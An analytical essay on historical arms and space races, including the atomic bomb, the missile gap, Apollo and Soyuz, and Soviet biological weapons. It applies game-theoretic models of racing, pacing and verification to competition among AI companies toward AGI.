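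American fear of a German atomic bomb faded more slowly than the evidence for one. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while any doubt remained. In November 1944, Allied investigators searched captured documents in Strasbourg and found that Germany had no bomb. According to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, this was eight months before the first American test. Groves was not fully convinced until spring 1945.

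The Manhattan Project continued even after it was clear that there was no race with Germany. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist who then left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that some colleagues stayed because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some because they thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others because they worried about their careers. He also recalls General Leslie Groves, the project's director, saying in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

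The money already spent gave the government another reason to finish the project. Preston (2016) puts the total cost at $2 billion, which was a little under 1% of US output in 1945, and the workforce at more than 150,000. By late 1944 the government had built most of the plants it needed, so completing a bomb cost much less than starting from nothing. Fear of Germany therefore explains when the project began but not why it continued.

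Haste also made the work more dangerous. At Hanford, in Washington State, operators extracted plutonium by dissolving used reactor fuel, which released radioactive iodine into the air. Each extra eight days of cooling would have halved the radioactive iodine in the fuel but delayed the plutonium. The releases peaked in 1945, when Germany was no longer a competitor.

### The missile gap

In August 1957, the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) that could reach the United States. American officials came to fear that the Soviets would soon have enough ICBMs to destroy US bombers on the ground and prevent retaliation. An intelligence estimate approved in February 1960 predicted 140–200 Soviet launchers by mid-1961. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a declassified CIA history, puts the true number at four.

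The next table shows how American forecasts for mid-1963 changed. The Soviets actually had 91 launchers by then.

| Date of forecast | Main estimate of launchers in mid-1963 | Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 400 (CIA director's choice) | 700 |
| June 1961 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 | 250 |

American analysts had good evidence that the Soviets were testing missiles but almost none that they were deploying them. The analysts assumed that the Soviets would build their first working model in large numbers, but that model was so bulky and hard to fuel that the Soviets built only a few and waited for a better one. British analysts made more accurate estimates of ICBMs from much the same raw intelligence, so a shortage of information does not fully explain the American error.

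The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* points out that the Air Force also stood to gain from high estimates, because they supported its case for more weapons. Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, later said that the Air Force had misread the data in good faith.

Satellite photographs did much to correct the estimates. The first usable ones came in August 1960, three months after the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane and ended such flights over their territory. Other evidence supported the correction. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported in spring 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax. Test launches also showed that the Soviets were developing a replacement for their first ICBM.

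By September 1961, analysts believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where Soviet ICBMs were likely to be. Failing to find missiles was therefore stronger evidence of a small force than it had been when most of the country was still unseen. They thought a typical missile complex had eight launchers, so a force of 200 would have needed 25 complexes, and the analysts should have found about a dozen. They had found three under construction and two other possible sites. The declassified estimate, which the State Department published as *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), put the Soviet force at 10–25 launchers, while the Air Force still believed there were about 50.

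The build-up continued after better information ended the scare. McNamara recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that when he took office, the United States had about 6,000 nuclear warheads for long-range attack and the Soviets had about 300. Yet in December 1962, more than a year after the gap had disappeared, he advised President Kennedy to work out how many weapons the country needed and then "double it and buy it", according to Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014). By the time of McNamara's *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967), the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers on land and 656 Polaris launchers on submarines.

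In 1967 McNamara argued that each country's build-up, or even the possibility of one, made the other build more. Wohlstetter (1974) disputed the idea that American exaggeration of Soviet forces had driven an arms race. He pointed out that the United States had underestimated Soviet deployments for much longer than it had overestimated them, and that American spending on long-range nuclear forces had fallen since 1961. The missile gap probably led the United States to build more missiles, but it cannot explain the whole arms race.

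Fear of a surprise attack also led the Air Force to fly bombers with nuclear weapons on board, so that some would survive. In January 1961, one of these bombers broke apart over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government safety engineer concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had stopped one of the bombs from exploding.

### The Moon race

In May 1961, a month after the Soviet Union put the first person into orbit, Kennedy proposed landing a person on the Moon by the end of the decade. For more than three years, the United States was racing against a Soviet landing programme that was natural to assume but that Soviet leaders did not formally commit to until August 1964.

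There is unusually direct evidence that preemption drove US space spending. In a taped meeting in November 1962, President Kennedy told the head of NASA that the country shouldn't be spending so much unless it was to beat the Soviets, because "I'm not that interested in space". NASA's spending peaked in 1966 at about $5.9 billion, or 4.4% of the federal budget.

Both countries had fatal accidents in 1967. On January 27, three American astronauts died in a fire during a launch-pad test, less than a month before their planned flight. The cabin was full of pure oxygen, in which fire spreads very fast. The fire burst the cabin in about 15 seconds, but the hatch took at least 90 seconds to open.

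*Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), a report by the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences, found that nobody had classified the test as hazardous. The committee could find no explanation for this except complacency after hundreds of hours of successful tests with pure oxygen. It also criticised careless work, such as leaving a wrench socket in the spacecraft.

Schedule pressure was part of the background to the fire. American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport* reports that a NASA review had found that the spacecraft's manufacturer, North American Aviation, missed so many deadlines that NASA had to reschedule the whole programme. Staff also changed the test procedures at the last minute, but NASA's review board found that this had not contributed to the fire. A team behind schedule may have had less time to question a test that seemed routine, but the committee's main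 explanation was overconfidence.

The Soviet accident fits the idea of a dangerous rush better. In March 1967, Nikolai Kamanin, who oversaw cosmonaut training, blamed the American deaths on unnecessary haste and said the Soviets were in no such hurry. Six weeks later, they launched Vladimir Komarov in Soyuz 1, and he died when its parachutes failed. The spacecraft was new and had failed in all three of its uncrewed test flights. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the last of these flights would have killed anyone on board.

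The Space Review's *Fifty years later* attributes the decision to launch partly to political pressure. Soviet leaders wanted a success in time for several anniversaries that year, and their country had not flown anyone for two years while the Americans had flown ten missions. Managers also discouraged dissent. The chief designer, Vasily Mishin, later complained of constant pressure from above but denied that deadlines had caused any errors. Most engineers had supported a crewed flight. The parachute system had passed at least four drop tests, so another uncrewed flight might not have revealed the defect.

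After fatal accidents in 1967, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union flew another crew until October 1968. Because both stopped for about a year and a half, neither lost much ground to the other. An AI company that pauses alone after an accident could lose ground to rivals that keep working.

Fear of the Soviets later helped bring one American mission forward. NASA's lunar lander was behind schedule, and the CIA had warned that the Soviets might soon send people around the Moon, so NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon without a lander in December 1968. The race effectively ended when Apollo 11 landed the following July. The Soviet Moon rocket failed in all four of its launches between 1969 and 1972.

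### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons in November 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons but did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

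The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded the weapons programme it banned. It created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that came to employ tens of thousands of people. Some of those who ran it believed the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed this until December 1991, when he visited former American weapons sites and found no such programme. People who were secretly breaking the treaty may have found it easy to believe their rival was doing the same.

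The secrecy also hid an accident in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Alibek wrote that workers had failed to replace an air filter. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the military cause until 1992.

Western governments suspected a violation after the leak, but learned the scale of the programme only when a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Satellites were much less useful than they had been for missiles, because a vaccine plant can look much like one that makes weapons. President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in 1992, but British and American inspectors never gained access to Russia's main military laboratories, so outsiders could not confirm that all the work had stopped.

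The United States gave up biological weapons partly because it saw little use for them when it already had nuclear ones, so it lost little when the Soviets cheated. An AI company that stopped automating its research while a rival secretly continued might lose far more, which is why proposals to limit AI focus so heavily on verification.

### When talk of a race creates one

Some of these races may have started with rumours about a rival. According to Time's *The Bomb That Didn't Go Off*, the physicist Werner Heisenberg said that Germany quickly set up its uranium project after hearing that the United States had funded atomic research. According to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, the US government had not funded a bomb before the war. If Heisenberg was right about what the Germans had heard, a false rumour of an American project helped start a German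 one, and fear of the German project then led the Americans to build a bomb.

The rumours of a missile gap came partly from the Soviets themselves. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power. At the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Tim Naftali explained that the Soviets were bluffing because they knew they were behind and feared an American attack. The bluff gave Kennedy, then a presidential candidate, a reason to call for more American missiles. An AI company that exaggerates its progress to impress investors could provoke its rivals in the same way.

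American deception may have had a similar effect on biological weapons. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former US diplomat, has argued that American agents passed the Soviets false information suggesting that the United States was still running a secret programme. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the Soviets also had their own military reasons to want the weapons.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply a related argument to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. They argue that well-informed governments would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. Announcing that a race has begun could then be enough to start one. In 2024, a US congressional commission called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, to develop artificial general intelligence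 first. Chinese officials could reasonably have taken that as a sign that the US would no longer agree to restraint.

But some rivals are further ahead than their competitors realise. Houghton notes that American experts expected the first Soviet atomic bomb in 1953 at the earliest, almost four years after the Soviets tested one. Biopreparat was far larger than Western governments knew. A government that dismissed every warning about a rival as race talk would have been badly wrong in both cases.

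### What carries over to companies

The most useful parallel for AI companies is probably Compton's way of estimating the German threat. A company whose AI agents are speeding up its research has reason to suspect that its rivals are getting a similar speedup. This inference is safer than Compton's because the leading companies use similar methods and can test one another's products. But they cannot see one another's unreleased models, so their fear of a rival may depend heavily on how well their own research is going.

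The atomic bomb also complicates an earlier test for preemption, which is whether a company spends less when its rivals fall behind. A company could start spending out of fear and still continue after its rivals fall behind, because it would have a strong reason to use the data centres it had built.

Companies also differ from governments in how long they can afford to race. The United States could pay for a Moon landing out of taxes without expecting it to earn anything. A company that spends too much on a race can go bankrupt, so a fall in investment could end an AI race even if the companies still feared each other. But AI companies earn money as they go, and they would want better research tools even without a rival, whereas Kennedy would have had little reason to pay for Apollo without one.

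Coming second was also worth more in the nuclear race than in the space race. The Soviet Union was the second country to build an atomic bomb, and its bomb still helped protect it from attack. Reaching the Moon second was worth so little that the Soviets gave up. The second AI company to automate its research could still sell good products, though it might never catch up with the first.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes a disagreement over whether speed or uncertainty is the greater danger. Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open race could be safer, because countries would spend less time guessing about each other. Miles Brundage argues that speed itself leads developers to neglect safety. The missile gap supports Kreps's concern, and Soyuz 1 supports Brundage's. However, openness does not require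 speed, since satellite photographs corrected the missile estimates without accelerating missile production.

These cases cannot show how often fear of a rival is mistaken. Historians study them because they were dramatic and left extensive records, and pay much less attention to races that never began. Sweden, for example, worked towards an atomic bomb for years and gave up in the 1960s. Even if a random sample of four races had all involved a serious misjudgement, the true share could still be as low as 40%, at 95% confidence.

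## When shared danger makes rivals hold back

In the Cold War arms races, governments mostly feared each other. The people who run AI companies say they also fear the technology, since a disaster caused by one company's AI could ruin all of them. Economists disagree about whether a great enough danger would make the companies slow down, largely because their models use different assumptions about what a rival will do if a firm holds back.

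### Why the danger might make no difference

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms may race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even at an expected loss, because a disaster caused by a rival would hurt them anyway. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that the harm from a shared disaster, however large, has no effect on the race. In Tan's model, two rivals, either companies or countries, compete to deploy AGI, and the first to do so takes nearly all of the reward.

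Suppose AGI is worth $50 billion to the first firm to deploy it and nothing to the second. Deploying costs $10 billion and has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that would cost each firm $500 billion. A firm that deploys first can expect to lose $70 billion, because the 80% chance of gaining $50 billion is worth $40 billion, the risk of disaster has an expected cost of $100 billion, and deployment costs $10 billion. A firm that lets its rival deploy can expect to lose $100 billion, because it faces the same danger and wins nothing. Deploying first is therefore better by $30 billion. If the disaster cost ten times as much, the expected losses would rise to $970 billion and $1,000 billion, and the difference would still be $30 billion.

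With these numbers, deploying first is better than following whenever AGI is worth more than $12.5 billion. A firm with no rival would take the risk only if AGI were worth at least $137.5 billion. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". If a disaster would do more damage, the upper figure rises and the region widens.

### What the argument assumes

To test this argument, suppose that a firm's own AI would cause a disaster with probability p and its rival's would cause one with probability q. If the firm waits, its rival deploys with probability m. The firm's gain from deploying first is then:

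(1 − p)V − I − (p − mq)D

V is the value of AGI to the winner, I is the cost of deploying it, and D is each firm's loss in a disaster. D drops out only when p equals mq, which holds in Tan's main case because both firms' AI is equally dangerous (p = q) and the rival is certain to deploy (m = 1).

If the rival might also wait, the danger matters again. In the example, the gain from deploying first becomes $30 billion minus $100 billion times the chance that the rival would wait. Waiting is better for a firm that thinks this chance is above 30%. If the disaster cost twice as much, the threshold would be 15%. This situation is closer to the nuclear standoff that Tan uses as a contrast, in which a country that does not attack can expect to survive.

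The danger can also make a firm hold back if its rival would deploy later. In Tan's model, AGI becomes safer as researchers spend more time on safety. Suppose the rival would spend another year on safety, cutting the risk of disaster from 20% to 10%. The firm would then lose $50 billion on average by letting the rival win and $70 billion by deploying now, so it would rather come second.

A firm that thinks its rival is less careful reacts in the opposite way. If the rival's AI had a 25% chance of causing a disaster, the gain from deploying first would rise from $30 billion to $55 billion, and a costlier disaster would raise it further. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium" and cites the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as having justified their companies' progress in roughly this way. If every company believes it is the most careful, a greater danger could speed them all up.

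Tan's cancellation therefore best describes the end of a race, when a rival is about to deploy an AI that is no safer. Tan accepts that the pressure is weaker earlier. A leader that could verify its rival was years from AGI could weigh costs and benefits as if it had no rival. But a follower that saw the leader about to finish might rush out an unsafe system, which is one reason Tan proposes liability and prize-sharing.

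Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. This seems too strong, because an accident that frightened both firms could make each think the other was more likely to wait. In the example, a 30% chance that the other firm waits is enough to make a firm hold back.

### When mutual restraint is stable

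Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND, an American research organisation. They model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risks. One of the two is certain to develop AGI. If either accelerates, both face an expected loss, c, from the added danger.

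Suppose the first country to get AGI gains $100 billion and the second gains $40 billion. Two countries that choose the same pace are equally likely to be first, but a country that holds back while its rival accelerates has only a 20% chance. The table shows each country's expected gain for shared costs of $10 billion and $25 billion.

| Outcome for the country | Shared cost of $10 billion ($ billion) | Shared cost of $25 billion ($ billion) |
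|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 70 | 70 |
| It accelerates alone | 78 | 63 |
| It holds back alone | 42 | 27 |
| Both accelerate | 60 | 45 |

With a shared cost of $10 billion, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With a shared cost of $25 billion, a country that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too. The change happens when:

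c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

Here x is the chance that a country holding back beats one that accelerates, and A and B are the gains from coming first and second. The right side is what a country gains from its better odds if it accelerates alone, which is $18 billion in the example.

Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large the shared cost c is. If its rival accelerates, a country bears that cost either way, so it gains $18 billion by accelerating too, which is the same cancellation as Tan's. If c is $25 billion, a country should hold back only if it is at least 72% sure that its rival will. If c is $90 billion, it needs to be at least 20% sure.

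Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe a choice made before a race begins, while the players in Tan's model are already racing and can assume their rivals will accelerate. But that assumption needs justification, because a country already in a race could still slow down if it had good reason to think its rival would follow.

Restraint is easier to sustain if countries choose their pace repeatedly and respond to what their rivals did before. Suppose that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, that income in the meantime does not depend on pace, and that if one country accelerates, the other accelerates permanently from the next round. Accelerating first then gives a country a one-round advantage, but AGI will probably not arrive in that round. A shared cost of $1.8 billion is enough to sustain restraint, compared with $18 billion if countries choose only once. If AGI has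 a 50% chance of arriving in each round, the figure rises to $9 billion. Restraint may therefore become harder as AGI gets closer, which fits Tan's prediction of a final rush.

AI companies could be less willing to hold back, since a company that moves faster can earn income from better models before anyone builds AGI. Abraham and colleagues also assume that the added danger disappears entirely if both countries hold back. If careful development were nearly as dangerous as racing, they would have much less reason to agree to it.

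### Advancing no faster than safety

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies pacing, which means advancing capability no faster than safety work can keep up. In the model, two firms can each develop AI at any speed from zero to full speed and can change speed at any time. The safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a fixed fraction g of full speed. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, there is some risk at each moment of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

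Before a disaster, a firm's profit is:

e^(αA − βB)

A is now the firm's own capability and B is its rival's, each measured in years of full-speed development. The firm's profit rises at the rate α with its own progress and falls at the smaller rate β with its rival's. Suppose that α is 0.30, β is 0.20 and g is 0.5. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows by 10% a year, since it gains 30% from its own progress and loses 20% to its rival's. If both pace at half speed, each firm's profit grows by 5% a year.

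Racing therefore adds 5 percentage points to annual growth but exposes both firms to disaster. If the hazard rate is constant above the threshold, joint pacing is worth more than joint racing when the hazard rate exceeds:

(1 − g)(α − β)

This threshold is 5% a year in the example. Below it, pacing cannot last, because either firm would speed up even if it expected its rival to race in response. Above it, pacing is an equilibrium if each firm immediately sees what the other does. If one firm speeds up, its rival does too, and the resulting race is worth less to the first firm than pacing.

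Racing is still an equilibrium at hazard rates between 5% and 15%. If two firms are level and one slows down, the other keeps advancing, so the danger remains and the slower firm loses ground. A firm with a lead has more influence over the danger, which depends on its capability alone. By dropping to half speed at the safety threshold, it gives up 15 percentage points of profit growth but avoids the danger until its rival catches up. When the hazard rate is above (1 − g)α, or 15% a year, slowing down is worthwhile even against a rival that never does, so always racing is no longer an equilibrium, though pacing still is.

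Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier. If g were 0.8, pacing would be possible at hazard rates above 2%, and always racing would stop being an equilibrium above 6%. Stronger rivalry can also make pacing easier. If a rival's progress lowered a firm's profit by 28% a year instead of 20%, pacing would be possible at hazard rates above 1%, because the firms would gain very little from a race in which each cancelled out most of the other's progress.

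These hazard rates are very high. At 4% a year, both firms would race even though the chance of a disaster within ten years would be 33%. The firms in the model lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if the firms also cared about harm to society.

Managers might also care about their own lives. With a discount rate of 15%, pacing makes each firm worth ten years of its current profit. If managers also valued their own survival at that amount, joint pacing would beat joint racing once the hazard rate reached about 3.4%, instead of 5%. This difference shrinks as profits grow. Fear for their lives would give managers a reason to want an agreement, but it would not persuade them to slow down alone while a level rival raced, since the rival could kill them anyway.

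Even firms that would like to pace may not do so if capability is already too far ahead of safety. At a hazard rate of 10%, two evenly matched firms would pause to let safety catch up if catching up took no more than about 3.2 years. If it took longer, they would keep racing, because they would forgo growth and still face the danger throughout the pause. An agreement that would work today might therefore fail after a few more years of racing.

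### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

So far, each firm has seen its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose new capability stays hidden until they deploy it after a fixed delay. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. If the delay is one year and developing safely halves a firm's speed, a firm that races in secret gains a lead equal to six months of full-speed development, and keeps it when both firms race afterwards.

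The next table gives the longest delay at which pacing can survive, using the same numbers and a discount rate of 15%.

| Hazard rate above the safety threshold (per year) | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 5.5% | 6 months |
| 6% | 1 year |
| 7% | 2 years |
| 10% | 5.8 years |

At a hazard rate of 15% or more, pacing can be an equilibrium with any delay, because the danger alone is enough to make a firm pace. However, joint racing is also an equilibrium at every hazard rate and with any delay.

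A delay of a few months seems harmless here unless the hazard rate is barely above 5%, but it could do more damage in a race to automate AI research. In the model, hidden capability earns nothing and causes no danger until a firm deploys it, and secret development is no faster than open development. An AI company, however, could use a hidden AI system to build the next one faster, and the hidden system could cause a disaster inside the company. In Gan's takeoff scenario, where capability rises 28 times as fast at the end as at the beginning, a few months of secret racing would bring a far larger lead.

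Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to embedded evaluators from an organisation such as METR. This conflicts with the reasons for secrecy covered earlier. A leader that wants its rivals to pace has to show them how advanced its models are, but doing so may only make them hurry if the hazard rate is too low to sustain pacing.

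### When firms stop for good

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a simpler and more drastic choice. Each firm advances at full speed until it stops permanently. The danger comes only from pushing the technology further, so it ends when both firms have stopped.

If firms can see each other stop, neither goes past the point at which:

growth in a firm's profit from continuing while its rival stands still ≤ hazard rate

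With the earlier profit numbers, the left side is 30% a year, so the firms stop when the hazard rate reaches 30%. They would do better to stop together at 10%, because their profits grow by 10% a year when both advance. But a firm that stopped at 10% would see its rival carry on alone to 30%. If the hazard rate starts at 5% and doubles every year, it reaches 10% after one year and 30% about 19 months later. Firms that get through the first year without a disaster then face a 25% chance of one before they stop.

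At 30%, being able to see each other stop solves the problem, because each firm knows that if it stops, its rival will notice and won't want to continue alone. This reasoning fails if detection is too slow. At a constant hazard rate of 40%, each firm wants to stop if the other does, but racing until disaster strikes is still an equilibrium if a firm takes more than about 6.7 years, on average, to discover that its rival has stopped. With faster detection, both firms eventually stop, but each would prefer the other to go first, so they stop later than they should. The extra time they spend racing shrinks roughly in proportion to the detection delay.

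These delays are so long that slow detection alone looks like a minor obstacle. Distrust is a more serious one. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be facing a rival that would never stop, whatever it saw. Trust is the probability a firm gives to its rival being rational. The effect of trust depends on how long detection takes:

| Average time to detect a stop | Trust below which firms always race until disaster | Trust above which stopping first can pay |
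|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 40% | 67% |
| 3 years | 44% | 54% |
| 1 year | 29% | 29% |

With a three-year delay, firms whose trust is below 44% race until disaster in every equilibrium, even if both are rational. Between 44% and 54%, they may stop together immediately or race forever, depending on what each expects. Above 54%, a firm would rather stop first than join an endless race, so a race between two rational firms becomes less likely as trust rises. With a one-year delay and 80% trust, the chance that two rational firms never stop is at most about 1%.

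The table also shows that faster detection can make things worse at first. When trust is 42% and detection takes four years, the firms can agree to stop on the same day. Each is tempted to continue until it has confirmed that the other stopped, but that would mean about four more years at a 40% hazard rate. If detection takes three years, the risk of continuing while checking is low enough that neither firm keeps to the agreement, and they race until disaster. If detection takes one year, a rational rival would follow so soon that stopping first becomes worthwhile, and the chance that two rational firms race forever falls to at most 32%.

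This result should not count for much against better monitoring of AI companies. It assumes that stopping is permanent, so a firm that stops too early is easy to exploit. An AI company can restart a paused training run the same day it finds that a competitor has cheated. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where firms can respond like this, shorter delays only help. The result is more relevant to steps that are hard to reverse, such as dismantling a data centre or letting a research team go.

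Danger that continues after firms stop is a more general problem. For example, thieves may already have copied a dangerous model. Stopping then keeps the hazard rate from rising but does not eliminate the existing hazard. With a discount rate of 15% and a hazard rate that rises by 6 percentage points a year, a firm is just willing to stop when the hazard rate is 5%. At 25% it would carry on, because it already expects to lose so much of its future that a little more danger would take away less. Fudenberg and Koh call this the "nothing left to lose" effect. A greater shared danger can therefore prolong a race, at least if safety research cannot be expected to reduce that danger.

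These examples all have two firms, and trust is harder with more firms. If a company is 90% sure that any given rival will stop, and its four rivals decide independently, it can be only 66% sure that all four will stop.

### What company leaders say

Several leaders of AI companies have said they would slow down if their rivals did. Fudenberg and Koh report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Anthropic later wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

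In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the heads of some of the largest AI companies had joined the call, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX. Hassabis also expressed support. The July open letter on pacing had 1,386 signatures from employees of leading AI companies, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI.

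These statements are consistent with the companies being in the middle region of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where both pacing and racing are equilibria. Each company would prefer that everyone slow down, but none wants to do it alone. This also fits Anthropic's view that a pause by one company would change who was in front but accomplish much less than a joint pause.

But a company in a prisoner's dilemma might say the same things. In the earlier table, with a shared cost of $10 billion, a country does best when it accelerates and its rival holds back. A player with those payoffs would promise restraint if that persuaded its rival to slow down. A company's talk of a conditional pause is therefore weak evidence that it would keep its side of the agreement.

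Accepting inspection would be better evidence, because a company that planned to cheat would have more to lose from it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses later proposals from Amodei, which include placing evaluators inside AI companies with employee-like access. Even this requires little of a company until its competitors accept the same terms. Verification would also be difficult because, as Anthropic points out, companies can hide training runs far more easily than countries can hide missile silos. Anthropic adds that a pause would need agreed rules for when it starts and ends, and someone to settle disputes.

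Slowing down could also benefit some companies more than others. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race when he called for a slower one. If every company slowed by the same amount, Anthropic could spend less to keep its lead. Fudenberg and Koh's version of pacing is less favorable to the leader, which has to slow down while the follower continues at full speed until it catches up. If Anthropic agreed to let OpenAI catch up this way, it would be hard to argue that it supports pacing to protect its lead.

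## Rules that change the reward for coming first

Company leaders who say they would slow down if their rivals did are in effect asking for a limit on development that binds every competing company at once. Governments could also reduce the reward for finishing first, make accidents more expensive for whoever causes them, or change what rivals can learn from each other. A rule that doesn't change the reward for finishing first may make AI safer in some ways without slowing the race.

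### A limit on everyone's speed

Gan calculates what a common rule could achieve in the takeoff scenario described earlier. Each of three companies chooses what share of its compute to use for capability research. Safety research gets 5%, and customers get the rest. A catastrophe at any company destroys all three businesses, and a company that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

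In this model, a month's delay lowers a company's expected value by 0.25% because its profits arrive later, and by another 2.5% because its rivals become more likely to win the prize. A company that slows down alone removes only a third of the danger that all three companies could remove by slowing down together. If a common rule delays all three by a month, none of them loses ground to a rival, so each loses only the 0.25%, and together they achieve the full reduction in danger.

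The next table shows how much a month's delay by all three companies would have to lower the total hazard (the hazard rate added up over the takeoff) for them to accept the delay. The two middle rows each remove one reason for racing.

| | Hazard reduction needed | Compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.083 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
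| Each company counts all the danger its own research adds | 0.028 | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Finishing early does not help to win the prize | 0.0075 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.0025 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest for the prize alone lowers it by 63 points, or 91% of the total. But if companies already had to count all the danger they create, removing the contest would lower it by only 27 more points, or 39% of the total. Gan averages the two shares and attributes about 65% of the reduction to the contest. The order matters because a company that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates will accept three times as much danger for the same gain. If full-speed development had a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the contest's average share would fall to 44%, and the risk that companies impose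 on each other would matter slightly more than the contest.

Restraint by one company alone would reduce the risk of catastrophe only about a quarter as much as the common rule does. If one of the three cut its capability research to 0.06% of its compute, the others would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 57%. The restrained company would also almost certainly lose the prize.

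A common rule that could delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year would be much less effective. The best limit would then be 7.7% of compute, and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

The 18 months and the 75% are illustrative inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of the contest to make racing companies use half their compute for research. The model can therefore show what a rule might change if companies race this hard, but not whether they do. It also assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months, which would multiply it by about 2,900 in 69 months. By then, 0.06% of a company's compute would be more than its total at the start.

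The calibration fails if a full-speed takeoff would last less than about 13 months. Each month near the most dangerous capabilities then carries so much risk that delay removes less danger, and using half of compute for research is not an equilibrium however strong the contest is. The calibration also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because companies would then use more than half their compute for research even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5–10%, although the researchers were not asked to assume a full-speed takeoff.

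Companies still race in these cases. If Gan keeps the original strength of the contest and shortens the takeoff to 12 months, companies use 95% of their compute for capability research. A more basic condition for slowing down is that safety researchers make good use of the extra time. If they learned nothing during a delay, going slowly would only prolong the danger, so neither racing companies nor a common rule would slow development in this model.

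### Publishing every result

Gan finds that open publication could slow companies as much as a common rule. If all three companies published their capability findings immediately, they would work from the same knowledge. A company that did more research would then bring its rivals' success forward as much as its own, so the extra research would not help it win the prize.

Publication would also change how a company weighed the danger. One company's research would move the shared frontier a third as far as the same effort by all three, so it would bring a third of the time saved and a third of the added danger. The company would therefore face the same ratio of time saved to added danger as under a common rule.

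Here, spillovers slow the field down by removing the reward for being first, although they usually seem to speed up a field because nobody has to repeat a rival's work. This fits the earlier finding that fast copying can discourage preemption.

Real releases fall short of this ideal, most obviously because they take time. Google DeepMind reportedly delays strategic papers by six months. In Gan's model, a company six months ahead of two level rivals has a 44% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level, so a delay that long would restore some of the advantage of coming first. Companies also keep some research private, and foreign rivals could read anything published. Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals and people who might use a published method to do deliberate harm.

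Companies would need a strong reason to publish findings they now keep secret. Disclosing how much compute they use for safety is a much smaller step, but it would not have the same effect because rivals would not get the findings that produce a lead.

### Sharing the prize

Making the prize depend less on speed would also slow the race. In Gan's model, if a head start improved a company's odds half as much, the companies would use 8% of their compute for capability research and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 49%. This is nearly as good as a shared rule that delays the takeoff by a year.

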